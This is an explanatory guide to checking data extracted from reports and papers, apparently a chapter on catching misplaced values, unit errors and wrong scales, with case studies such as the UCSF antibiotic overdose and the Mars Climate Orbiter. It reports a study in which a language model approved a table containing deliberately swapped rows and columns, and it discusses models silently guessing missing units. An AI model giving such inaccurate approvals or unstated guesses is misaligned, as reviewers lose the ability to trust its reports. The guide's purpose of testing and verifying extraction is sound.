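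A weighted modulus-11 code can detect both changed and swapped digits. It multiplies each digit by its position, counted from the right, and the sum must be a multiple of 11. The check digit takes position 1, so 4092 gives 4×5 + 0×4 + 9×3 + 2×2, or 51. A check digit of 4 brings this to 55, and the full number is 40924. If somebody swaps the 0 and the 9 and types 49024, the program rejects it because the sum is 64, which is not a multiple of 11.

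Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes the sum by the difference between them, because their positions differ by one. That difference is between 1 and 9, so it is never a multiple of 11. Changing one digit changes the sum by its position times the size of the change. For identifiers of up to ten digits, both factors are smaller than 11, and since 11 is prime, their product can't be a multiple of it. The drawback is that the check digit sometimes has to be 10, which is written as X in the older ten-digit book numbers (ISBNs).

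A check digit gives less protection against larger errors. About one in ten randomly chosen numbers pass the Luhn test, and about one in 11 pass the modulus-11 test. An identifier can also be valid but belong to a different company.

### Numbers without a check digit

Doses, prices and sales figures have no check digit, so a reviewer has to check them against other information. If the output has no total to compare them with, the reviewer may be able to calculate the correct figure. For example, a child who weighs 18 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram should receive 270 milligrams, so a recorded dose of 720 milligrams is wrong.

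A company's report may also state how much sales grew. If sales abroad were 5,200 last year and the report gives growth of 5.2%, this year's figure can't be 5,742, which would mean growth of 10.4%. But this check would miss 5,471 written instead of 5,472, because both mean growth of about 5.2%.

Slonosky and colleagues checked typed figures against related measurements. Two thermometers in the open air should give similar readings, and a day's maximum temperature can't be lower than its minimum. These comparisons can expose a 37 typed for 73, but they are less useful for a 57 typed for 51, which the researchers list among the errors that are difficult to correct automatically. The rule of nine doesn't help much here either, because it only works on figures that should match exactly, and two thermometers normally differ a little.

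A program can also search each company's report for every number the analyst's table lists for that company. If 5,742 doesn't appear in the report, the analyst should look at that cell. This takes far less time than opening 100 reports by hand, but the program has to allow for different formats, such as 5472 and 5,472. A short number like 40 will probably appear somewhere by chance, even if it's wrong in the table. If the report is a scan, the searched text may contain the same recognition error as the table.

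The analyst has to compare the remaining numbers in the table with the report digit by digit, again starting with the report and reading each digit separately ("five, four, seven, two"). The decimal point, the sign and the number of digits should also be compared. Retyping the number from the report and having a spreadsheet compare the two entries is safer, according to the experiments with double entry.

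Even a perfect comparison with the source can't reveal an error in the source itself. Some of the weather observers wrote 15 for 51 on a summer's day, and a transcriber who entered 15 had copied correctly. Slonosky and colleagues therefore checked separately whether a value matched the page and whether it was believable. They flagged the original entry and, where the intended temperature was clear, corrected the value in the converted data. An analyst working from a scan made on one of the faulty Xerox machines would face the same problem, and could settle a doubtful digit only by finding the paper original or another copy made from it.

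## Checking that each number belongs where it stands

Searching a report for a number can expose a changed digit but not a misplaced value, because a misplaced value does occur in the report. The table below comes from an invented clinical trial in which one group of patients received a drug and a control group received a placebo.

| | Drug group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 60 | 58 |
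| Patients after six months | 52 | 49 |
| Recovered after six months | 26 | 14 |

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to extract from a table the number of patients in the control group after six months. The correct number is 49, but the model could return any of several wrong numbers from the same table.

| Value in the output | What the number really is | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Patients in the drug group after six months | Wrong treatment group |
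| 58 | Patients in the control group at the start | Baseline given for follow-up |
| 14 | Patients in the control group who recovered | Neighbouring row |

The model could also swap the two columns, putting all the drug group's numbers under the control group and vice versa.

A reviewer who searches the paper for 52 will find it in the right table, next to the correct number, and may well mark the cell as checked. Reading the output alone doesn't help much either, since 52 and 58 are both believable group sizes for this trial.

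Several studies suggest that language models put a real number in the wrong place more often than they invent one. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) tested how well a customised chatbot extracted data from 20 health studies. The wrong information it inserted typically came from another part of the same paper. For example, it gave the number of participants at the start as the number at follow-up. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. Missing and incorrect data made up 91% of the errors, and invented data were uncommon. The paper's definition of incorrect data includes values from the wrong population, outcome, time point or treatment group.

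Programs can also match measurements with the wrong dates or times. *Dementia-R1* (2026) describes a model that extracted dementia test scores from clinical notes. An audit of 600 notes found 11 wrong values (1.83%). These errors arose when a note contained results from several dates and the model assigned a score to the wrong visit. At that rate, the analyst's table of 2,000 cells would contain about 37 misplaced values. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) reports that a program gave a time of 6–9 hours, which belonged to a separate experiment, for a measurement made at 12 hours.

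### Starting from the label

To find misplaced values, a reviewer can start from the row and column labels instead of the number. In the trial, the check would go like this:

1. Hide the value in the output and read its full label: number of patients, control group, after six months.
2. Find the right table in the paper, then the row and the column, reading every heading above the column.
3. Write down the number where they meet, which is 49.
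4. Uncover the value in the output and compare the two.

If the output has 52, the reviewer will see the mismatch at once. Searching the paper for 52 is then useful because it shows where the wrong number came from and which other cells may have the same fault.

This method needs a precise label. "Number of patients" could mean the 58 who started or the 49 who remained. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which experts attach rules to each field, such as a rule to return the number of patients analysed instead of the number enrolled. The researchers examined 1,003 mismatches between extracted values and reference data, and 11% concerned fields with two defensible readings. Somebody has to decide what such a field means, however carefully a reviewer looks it up.

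A language model can also do worse when it sees the answer it has to check. Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for errors in other models' answers about tables, and found that those answers could lead it to miss errors. They therefore also gave it the correct answers, and it was then about 93% accurate, based on a manual inspection. A reviewer who looks up the cell first also has the correct value before seeing the output, though this evidence is about a model rather than people.

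Adding a second reviewer doesn't remove the problem if both see the extracted value first. In EviStreams, two reviewers check each value without seeing each other's entries, but both see the model's value, so both could accept the same wrong number.

### Missing values and wrong values

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, measured how often language models leave values out and how often they get them wrong. They used 58 clinical trials on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics from six published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 extracted the data using several methods, and the researchers compared their output with data that people had extracted from the same papers.

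| Type of error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 19,470 | 87.8% |
| Wrong value | 2,296 | 10.3% |
| Description too general | 267 | 1.2% |
| Wrong unit | 163 | 0.7% |

One of the wrong values was the size of a control group, recorded as 32 instead of 17. Another was the share of men in the intervention group, recorded as 10%, the figure for the whole trial, instead of 5%. The 10% is clearly misplaced, and the 32 may be too. The 10.3% also includes misinterpreted statistics, which fall in the same category.

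The missing fields are mostly visible errors, and the wrong values are mostly plausible ones. If a read-through caught 98% of the missing fields and 20% of the wrong values, which are rates the analyst invented, it would leave 389 missing fields and 1,837 wrong values. The wrong values would then make up more than four fifths of these remaining errors.

That result depends on how easily a reviewer notices the missing fields, since an entry of "not reported" may or may not be true. If the reviewer found only 90% of the missing fields, 1,947 would remain, slightly more than the number of wrong values.

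The benchmark also shows how an improvement can fill gaps without making the extracted values more reliable. Prompts tailored to each medical topic raised recall, the share of required values that the models extracted correctly, by an average of 14.8%. Precision, the share of extracted values that were correct, fell by 0.8%. As a rough illustration, suppose a table needs 1,000 values, recall rises from 50% to 65%, and precision falls from 90% to 89%. The number of correct values rises from 500 to 650, but the number of wrong ones also rises, from about 56 to 80.

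Gemini graded the results by comparing each extracted value with the reference value. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements on 96% of 900 sampled fields. The totals are therefore probably close, though some individual errors may be in the wrong category.

### Results for newer models

Studies of newer models have found that wrong values make up a larger share of errors. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, had four models extract 22 items from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. Wrong values made up 89.5% to 97.3% of each model's errors, almost the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Claude Opus 4.5 left out 26 of 2,002 items, and GPT 5.2 left out 101.

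The scoring exaggerates the number of wrong values because an answer had to match the reference exactly. For example, all four models scored zero on each article's main performance result, although they identified it correctly in at least 89% of the articles. Many of the other items required judgement, such as rating a study's risk of data leakage, so a wrong answer was not necessarily a number taken from the wrong place.

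Finding the number of people or scans in a study is closer to the analyst's task. GPT 5.2 got this number right in 4.4% of articles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 57.1%. Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models distinguished the main sample size from other numbers in the article.

Kosuri and colleagues give more direct evidence about misplaced values. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical studies and had an expert verify the cause of each of the 1,003 mismatches. The models were at fault in 298, leaving out a value or a whole row in 138 and confusing treatment groups, time points, patient groups, denominators or treatment plans in the other 160.

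These shares are not error rates, because the researchers deliberately included many of the lowest-scoring studies. The studies also differ too much in their documents and definitions to show that newer models misplace more values than older ones. They do show that misplaced values remain a problem with models from 2026, and that a reviewer who only fills in blanks can miss more than half of a model's errors.

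The reference data also contained errors. In 27% of the mismatches, or about 270 cases, the reference value was wrong, blank or incorrectly marked as not reported. That is almost as many as the models' errors. A reviewer whose look-up disagrees with the output should therefore reread the source before changing anything.

### A language model that approved exchanged rows and columns

Asking a language model to do the checking may not help. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten documents about planning policy and health. A person had already extracted the data into a table. The researchers added deliberate errors to it, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the table and the documents, and told it to compare each document with its row.

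| Deliberate error | Number | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 7 | 0 |
| Contents of two columns exchanged | 8 | 0 |
| Contents of rows exchanged | 10 | 0 |
| Unrelated text inserted | 4 | 1 |

The model found two of the 39 errors. Swapped rows and columns put the wrong content in 40 cells, and the model reported all 40 as correct, citing page numbers as the source.

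An entry can be wrong even when its page number is accurate. When the researchers swapped two columns, each excerpt still came from the right document, so a reader would find it on the cited page. But it was now under the wrong heading, so the table might list a policy's weakness as an opportunity. When they swapped rows, the excerpts came from a different document, so looking for them in the document named in the row should have exposed the error.

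Before the researchers added the errors, the model had also described the table as accurate and suggested mostly minor changes. It therefore gave much the same verdict on a good table and on one with dozens of wrong cells. Such a verdict has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives a reviewer almost no reason to trust the table.

The researchers tested one model from 2024 and deliberately kept the method simple, having the model review five documents at a time. The exchanged cells also contained passages of text, which are harder to compare than numbers. A newer model that checks one number at a time may do much better, but a reviewer would need evidence of that before relying on its approval.

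### Merged headers, page breaks and repeated labels

A person can see from the layout of a page which heading belongs to which column. Many extraction systems first convert the page to text, which can lose that information. Suppose a company's report prints "2025" once above two columns, for sales at home and abroad, and "2024" once above two more. After conversion, the table might contain these lines:

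| Line | Entries |
|---|---|
| Years | 2025, 2024 |
| Markets | At home, abroad, at home, abroad |
| Sales | 3,100, 5,472, 2,950, 5,200 |

There are two years but four sales figures. If the model matches them from left to right, it assigns 3,100 to 2025 and 5,472 to 2024. It then records the 2025 sales abroad as 2024 sales, even though it read every character correctly.

*TimeTox* (2026) found a related problem in clinical trial schedules, which often group several visits in one column. The study's program estimates how many days of a patient's time a trial will take. When a language model did the whole task in one step, it frequently miscounted the visits in grouped columns or made mistakes converting treatment cycles to days. In a test on 20 artificial schedules, the median error grew from two days too many after one month to 11.5 after a year. Results improved when the model extracted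 the schedule's structure first and did the calculation afterwards. The task included a lot of arithmetic, so the grouped columns explain only part of the error.

A page break can separate numbers from their headings. If a table continues on the next page without repeating its header, the model has to match the numbers to headings on an earlier page, and it may instead use the headings of another table on the new page. A reviewer who starts partway through a table should turn back to the page where it begins, because the nearest heading may belong to something else.

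Repeated labels cause errors even when the layout is intact. A company's report may have a row called "Total" in its tables of sales, costs and employees, and a medical paper may have a "Control" column in every table. Kosuri and colleagues trace some of the errors they found to similar tables placed close together and to adjacent columns for different time points. A reviewer should therefore check the table's title as well as the row and column.

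Yang and colleagues also blame dense tables with many similar rows and columns. They tested comparatively small models on questions about tables and found that, depending on the model, 5.7% to 46.5% of responses contained a wrong reference or an omission. Telling one model, Qwen3-8B, not to omit or miscite anything lowered its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Models often repeated an error after making it once, which is another reason to check more closely after finding one. Almost half of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still reached the right final answer, so a correct result doesn't prove that the numbers behind it are in the right place.

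EviStreams tries to prevent such errors by having the model first extract the columns that identify each row, such as a drug and its dose. The model then fills in the other cells one row at a time, with each row already identified. The evidence that this helps is weak. Replacing the program's whole multi-step process with a single prompt raised accuracy on table data for one set of studies, lowered it for another and hardly changed it for the other two.

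### Which consistency checks expose a misplaced value

A reviewer can detect some misplaced values without opening the source, because they make the numbers in the output inconsistent with each other. Whether this works depends on which numbers have moved. The table below gives invented results for three hospitals.

| Hospital | Patients | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 | 25% |
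| East | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| South | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Total | 150 | 64 | 43% |

Suppose a language model swaps the numbers of recovered patients at North and East. The column still adds up to 64. But North now has 30 recoveries among 40 patients, which is 75% instead of the stated 25%, and East has 10 among 50, which is 20% instead of the stated 60%. The reviewer can work out that the counts were swapped because each one matches the percentage in the other row.

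Other faults give different results:

| Fault | Do the columns still add up? | Do the counts still match the percentages? |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries at North and East exchanged | Yes | No |
| Recoveries at East copied from South | No | No |
| "Patients" and "Recovered" columns exchanged, including their totals | Yes | No |
| All numbers for North and East exchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Every number taken from another year's table | Yes | Yes |

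Swapping the "Patients" and "Recovered" columns also produces an impossible result, because more patients would have recovered than the hospital treated. But if all of a hospital's numbers move together to another row, they remain consistent with each other, and neither check can detect that they are next to the wrong name.

The percentage check can miss a small difference because of rounding, since 301 and 304 recoveries among 1,000 patients both round to 30%. Like the check on totals, it works only if the model copied the percentage from the source instead of calculating it.

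Swapping a company's domestic and foreign sales in the analyst's table leaves its total sales unchanged, but a comparison with the previous year may reveal the error. If the model swapped only this year's figures, domestic sales would appear to rise 85%, from 2,950 to 5,472, while foreign sales would appear to fall 40%, from 5,200 to 3,100. If it swapped the figures for both years, the two columns would show growth of 5.2% and 5.1%, and nothing would look unusual.

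The analyst can find that error by starting from the label. Checking domestic sales for both years in all 100 reports takes 200 look-ups, or about 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. Domestic and foreign sales are swapped, so finding one in the wrong column exposes both. The same look-ups would show whether the model had swapped all the numbers for two companies, as long as the analyst checks the company's name on each report.

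## Checking units and other assumptions the output does not state

A language model can copy a number's digits correctly, put them in the right row and column, and still get the number's scale, currency, period or definition wrong. As with the sales in thousands listed as millions, the digits match the source and the parts add up to the total, so neither check reveals the error.

A report usually gives all its sales figures in the same scale, so the reviewer only has to look it up once. At one minute per report, the analyst could check the scale behind all 600 sales figures in 100 minutes. Looking up every figure separately, at 30 seconds each, would take five hours.

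### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In 2013, staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 antibiotic tablets at once instead of one. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, calls the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. He interviewed everyone involved, and none of them lost their job.

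The boy had a rare disorder that caused repeated infections, and at home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, traces the overdose to an order screen that kept the last unit used. A resident, a doctor in training, had first ordered the drug in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The number of tablets was therefore

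(160 mg/kg × weight in kg) / (160 mg per tablet) = weight in kg

The two 160s cancel out, so the calculation gives one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. The computer calculated 38.5 tablets, which implies that he weighed 38.5 kilograms. The same mistake would have given a 70-kilogram adult 70 tablets.

| Stage | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The unit beside the 160, and an overdose alert | She closed the alert |
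| Pharmacist | The same unit, and another overdose alert | The pharmacist closed the alert |
| Dispensing robot | Nothing that the robot could detect | It packed the tablets |
| Nurse | The number of tablets | She had doubts, scanned a bar code and gave him the tablets |
| Patient | The number of tablets | He swallowed them |

The boy later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and numbness, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, but Wachter says in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the boy spent about an extra week in intensive care.

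The alerts worked, but the doctor and the pharmacist had learned to ignore them. Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* reports 30,000 pop-up alerts a month for doctors at UCSF and 160,000 for pharmacists. To use an invented figure, if 19 of those 190,000 alerts had concerned an error this serious, staff would have had to read 10,000 alerts on average to find each one. Wachter recommends removing any alert that people always dismiss, because such alerts make people less likely to read the next one.

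The order for "160 mg/kg" looked almost right. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) describes a talk in which Wachter explained that the staff saw the number they expected and overlooked the unit. He added that a handwritten order would have given the number of tablets. The error is easy to see when the dose is written as 39 tablets, so making that conversion could have exposed it before anybody packed them.

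By 2013, a $7 million robot had also replaced the hospital pharmacy technician who would once have counted out the tablets. Wachter told Lean Blog that a technician counting them from a jar would probably have stopped halfway to ask what was going on.

The nurse noticed that the number was strange. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She was working on an unfamiliar floor and didn't want to look foolish. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and when she scanned the first tablet, the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39. Wachter told Perna (2015) in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* that this ended her concerns.

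The scan should not have changed the nurse's view of whether the order made sense. It compares the tablets with the order, so it is just as likely to confirm a wrong order as a right one, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 for that question. A reviewer who compares an extracted number with a source cell likewise learns only that the two match.

She could have settled the question by calling the pharmacist or the doctor. Wachter wants hospitals to make it safe for staff to stop the process when something seems wrong. In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), he also suggests that clinicians commit to their own answer before seeing an AI tool's. For a dose or a sales figure, a rough estimate is enough, because a nurse who expects one or two tablets has reason to reject 39.

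### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as the spacecraft was about to enter orbit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was a program on the ground that calculated the effect of the thrusters in the wrong unit.

The program was supposed to give the impulse of each thruster firing, its force multiplied by its duration, in newton-seconds, but it used pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds is 44.5 newton-seconds. The navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. Comparing the numbers in the two programs would not have revealed the error, because they were the same. The written specification required newton-seconds, and the navigators assumed that the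 file followed it.

Each thruster firing had only a small effect, but there were many. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and fired its thrusters to slow them down. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made the wheels speed up. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft around every day to cancel the sunlight's effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators, so the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

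The navigators couldn't use the file for the first four months of the flight because it had other faults. They began using it in April 1999 and noticed within a week that it seemed to underestimate how much the firings changed the spacecraft's path, which left them five months to find out why.

The discrepancy was hard to measure. The navigators tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that direction. If they could have measured the whole effect, it would have been about 4.45 times the calculated one. An engineer might well have recognised that figure as the number of newtons in a pound of force.

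The investigators also found problems with how people had worked together. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, didn't know the spacecraft well and assumed it resembled an earlier one. The spacecraft had a single navigator, in a team that was running three missions at once. The team reported the discrepancy by e-mail instead of through the project's formal system for tracking problems, which would have required somebody to resolve it. The spacecraft's own computer used the right unit and sent its results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

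Later estimates of how close the spacecraft would come to Mars gave further warnings. The investigators put the minimum survivable altitude at 80 kilometres.

| Estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction | 226 km |
| During the week after the correction | 150–170 km |
| About one hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the correct unit | 57 km |

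Every estimate before arrival was above the limit, so the spacecraft still seemed likely to survive. But the estimates kept falling, and one of the navigators' three methods consistently gave a path closer to the planet. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft, but nobody had finished preparing for one.

On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. They found the unit error two days later. They might not have found it as quickly in April, when nobody knew that the discrepancy mattered, but two days of work would have been well worth spending to save the spacecraft. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Stone, director of the laboratory responsible for navigation, called it a "simple error" that his organisation had failed to recognise.

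When two figures for the same thing disagree, dividing one by the other can suggest why. A ratio of about 2.2 suggests pounds and kilograms, 2.54 suggests inches and centimetres, 12 suggests monthly and yearly figures, and 1,000 suggests a wrong scale. Such a ratio can occur by chance, but the reviewer can use it to decide what to look up first. If several pairs of figures have the same ratio, chance is a much less likely explanation.

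### When a range check works

A range check flags any value outside set limits. It can catch a unit error if the error changes the value by more than correct values normally vary. Unit errors multiply values, so the comparison is easiest with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

Suppose the natural logarithms of the correct values are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.2, and the upper limit is two standard deviations above the mean. About 95% of the correct values then lie between 67% and 149% of the typical value. If a unit error multiplies a value by f, its logarithm rises by ln f, and the chance that the check flags it is

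Φ((ln f)/σ − 2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean.

Reading pounds as kilograms multiplies a weight by 2.2. Since ln 2.2 is about 0.79, the error moves each value up by 3.9 standard deviations. A typical value is then 1.9 standard deviations above the limit, and the check flags about 97% of the wrong values. An error that multiplies values by 1.10 moves them up by only about half a standard deviation, since ln 1.10 is about 0.095, and the check flags about 6% of them. The check also flags about 2% of correct values, so an alert for the smaller error is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

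In 2,000 values that include ten errors of 2.2, the check would find nearly all ten and raise about 45 false alarms. If the ten errors were of 1.10 instead, it would probably find one or none and raise the same number of false alarms.

The result depends just as much on how widely the correct values vary. Company sales vary much more than the example assumes, because a list can include both small firms and multinationals. The last column of the table uses a σ of 2, so about 95% of companies have sales between 1/55 of the typical figure and 55 times that figure.

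| Error | Factor | Flagged if σ = 0.2 | Flagged if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars listed as euros, at $1.10 per euro | 1.10 | 6% | 3% |
| Pounds listed as kilograms | 2.2 | 97% | 5% |
| Newtons listed as pounds of force | 4.45 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| Thousands listed as millions | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 93% |

The analyst can reduce the variation by comparing each company's sales with its own sales for the previous year, because most companies change much less from one year to the next than they differ from each other. This works if only one of the two figures has the wrong unit. If the model made the same mistake for both years, the ratio is still correct and the comparison won't reveal the error.

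The limits also have to come from a source other than the column being checked. If the model puts a whole column in the wrong unit, the mean rises along with every value, so limits based on that column rise too. The check will then flag about as many values as it would if the unit were right. The analyst could base the limits on last year's table, on published figures for similar companies, or on other columns, such as the number of employees.

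Comparing a recorded weight with those of similar patients can help reveal a unit error. AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a nurse who recorded a child's weight of 25 pounds as 25 kilograms, more than twice the true 11.3 kilograms. The wrong figure would still fall within a range wide enough for children of all ages. The child's mother, a medical student, noticed the error on the discharge papers and asked a doctor to recalculate the antibiotic dose. The new dose was 113 milligrams, or 10 milligrams per kilogram. At the same rate, the wrong weight would have given 250 milligrams. The child had already received four of the larger doses but had only mild diarrhoea.

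A hospital computer can compare a child's entered weight with the weight expected for that child. State of Oregon's *EPIC Weight Alert* shows a warning for a 14-month-old girl whose entered weight was 5.2 kilograms and whose projected weight was 10 kilograms. Such an entry could occur if a child weighs 11.5 kilograms but somebody enters 11.5 as pounds, which the computer converts to 5.2 kilograms. The warning appears during typing and prompts the person to confirm the weight, so they can look at the scales again.

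A range check can't prevent an error if the person who sees the alert overrides it. In CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a patient's home medication list gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625 without a unit. She was taking 0.0625 milligrams, but the list that went with her to a rehabilitation facility gave 0.625 milligrams. A doctor there correctly converted this to 625 micrograms, because the facility's computer didn't accept milligrams. A pharmacist then saw a warning that the dose was above the daily maximum but overrode it without calling the doctor, even though hospital policy required the call, and the patient died.

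The main error in this case was a misplaced decimal point, and the missing unit may not have caused it. But converting the dose made the error harder to trace, because 625 doesn't look much like 0.0625 and anyone who checked only the conversion would have found it correct.

### Currencies, fiscal years, percentages and totals

Even when a number and its unit are correct, a reader can misunderstand the period the number covers. In 1994, a doctor ordered 4 grams of a chemotherapy drug per square meter of body surface "over four days" for Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the Boston Globe. The doctor meant that amount as the total for the four days, but the hospital gave it to her every day. She died three weeks later from damage to her heart, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Overdose*. Another patient received the same overdose around the same time and survived.

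The analyst's table could contain similar errors:

| Assumption | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Sales in thousands listed as millions | 1,000 times too high |
| Currency | Dollars listed as euros, at $1.10 per euro | 10% too high |
| Fiscal year | April 2024 to March 2025 listed as calendar 2025 | About 6% too low if sales grow 8% a year |
| Percentage | A rise from 40% to 42%, which is 5%, listed as 5 percentage points | 2.5 times too high |

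Wrong scales produce the largest errors, but a wrong currency or fiscal year is harder to notice because a difference of 6% or 10% is well within the normal variation between companies, and often within the variation from one year to the next. Even a currency symbol may not identify the currency, since companies in the United States, Canada and Australia can all write "$". The analyst has to find where the report names its currency.

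The fiscal year in the table ends in March 2025, so nine of its twelve months fall in 2024, though the company may call it "fiscal 2025". An analyst can catch the mistake of reading it as calendar 2025 by checking the date the year ends, not just the column heading. The error matters little in a rough ranking of companies by size, but it matters more in a comparison of how companies did in the same recession, because the figures cover different months.

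A reviewer can often check percentages by recalculating them. If a company's market share goes from 40% to 42%, it rises by 2 percentage points, or 5%. If the output gives only "rose by 5%", the new share could be 42% or 45%. It is safer to extract both shares along with the change, so that a reviewer can tell which is right.

### Standard errors read as standard deviations

Medical papers often report a result such as "34 ± 1.2" without saying next to it what the 1.2 means. It may be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients differ, or a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. For a group of n patients,

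standard error = standard deviation / √n

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, the groups' average scores differ by 3 points, and the standard deviation is 12. The standard error of each average is 12/√100, or 1.2. Researchers who combine trials that use different scales often divide the difference by the standard deviation to get a standardised mean difference, which here is 3/12, or 0.25. If a language model mistakenly uses the standard error instead, the result is 3/1.2, or 2.5.

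The mistake multiplies the effect by √n, so it distorts the results of large trials more, and these are the trials researchers usually trust most. With 25 patients per group the effect would be five times too large, and with 400 it would be 20 times too large.

Combining trials reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a meta-analysis includes five trials like this one, all with a true result of 0.25, and the model makes the mistake in one of them. The usual method gives more weight to more precise results, and under the standard formula the incorrect result would get a little over half the weight of each of the others. The combined effect would still be about 0.53, more than twice the correct value.

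A reviewer can detect this error in several ways:

- An effect of 2.5 is suspiciously large. If the scores are normally distributed, over 99% of treated patients would do better than the average control patient, compared with 60% for an effect of 0.25.
- Other trials that use the same scale should have similar standard deviations. A value of 1.2 would stand out among 11, 12 and 13.
- The paper may give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. With a standard deviation of 12, p is about 0.08. With 1.2, it would be far below 0.001.

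The opposite mistake is harder to notice because its result is believable. If the model mistakes the standard deviation of 12 for a standard error and multiplies it by √100 to convert it, the effect becomes 3/120, or 0.025, and the treatment seems to do almost nothing.

Errors in these calculations have reached published research. In 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues reported checking two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses that used standardised mean differences. In 17 of the meta-analyses (63%), they found errors for at least one of the two trials. In ten, they couldn't reproduce the published effect to within 0.1 for at least one trial. Common problems included wrong standard deviations, averages, numbers of patients and signs, so the 63% covers much more than confusion between standard errors and standard deviations.

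Some disagreements come from choices that a trial's report leaves open. For *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (2009), Tendal, Higgins and colleagues had ten people extract data from the trials in ten published reviews. Any two of them arrived at effects within 0.1 of each other for only 53% of the trials. Experienced researchers agreed 61% of the time and PhD students 46%. People made extraction errors, but they also chose different time points, scales, control groups and methods of calculation.

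A reviewer who gets a different effect from the one in the output can't assume that the output is wrong. Both calculations may use correctly copied numbers but different scales, so the reviewer needs to check the scales before comparing the results.

### Missing units and language models

When a report doesn't give a unit, a language model can ask for it, record that it is missing, or guess it without saying so. In a chat, the analyst can answer the question. If a program sends the model 100 reports overnight, nobody is there to answer, so the model has to record the missing unit or guess.

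The instructions can also be unclear even when the report is clear. An analyst may ask for the "number of employees" when a company gives both the average for the year and the number on the last day. Both are correct numbers from the right report, and the model has to choose one. Unless the output includes the definition used, the analyst may compare yearly averages for some companies with year-end figures for others.

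Benchmarks that count wrong units only partly measure this behaviour. In the test by Li and colleagues on clinical trials, wrong units made up less than 1% of all errors. Such a count doesn't distinguish misreading a printed unit from filling in a missing one, and it misses lucky guesses. If 95 of 100 companies report their sales in thousands, a model that always assumes thousands will be right 95% of the time without looking for the scale. In the analyst's table, a guessed "thousands" would look as normal as the default "mixed" did in the research-paper records.

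The analyst can test a model directly before using it:

1. Choose 20 reports whose scale is known, including several in millions as well as thousands.
2. Make copies of ten of them and remove every mention of the scale, including any in the notes or the text.
3. Run all 20 through the model with the instructions planned for the real job, using the altered copies in place of those ten originals.
4. For the altered reports, count how often the model says that the scale is missing. For the others, count how often it gives the right one.

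A model that answers "thousands" for all ten altered reports is guessing, even if that answer is right for most of them. The unaltered reports are just as important, because a model that always answers "not stated" would pass on the altered reports but be useless. Currency and fiscal year need their own tests, since a model may look for one and assume the other. The analyst should repeat the test after changing the model or the instructions.

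Asking the model to record each unit and its source makes an unstated guess easier to catch. But if the model supplies a scale for even one or two of the altered reports, the analyst has a good reason to spend the 100 minutes looking up the scale in all 100 reports.

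## Asking for output that can be checked

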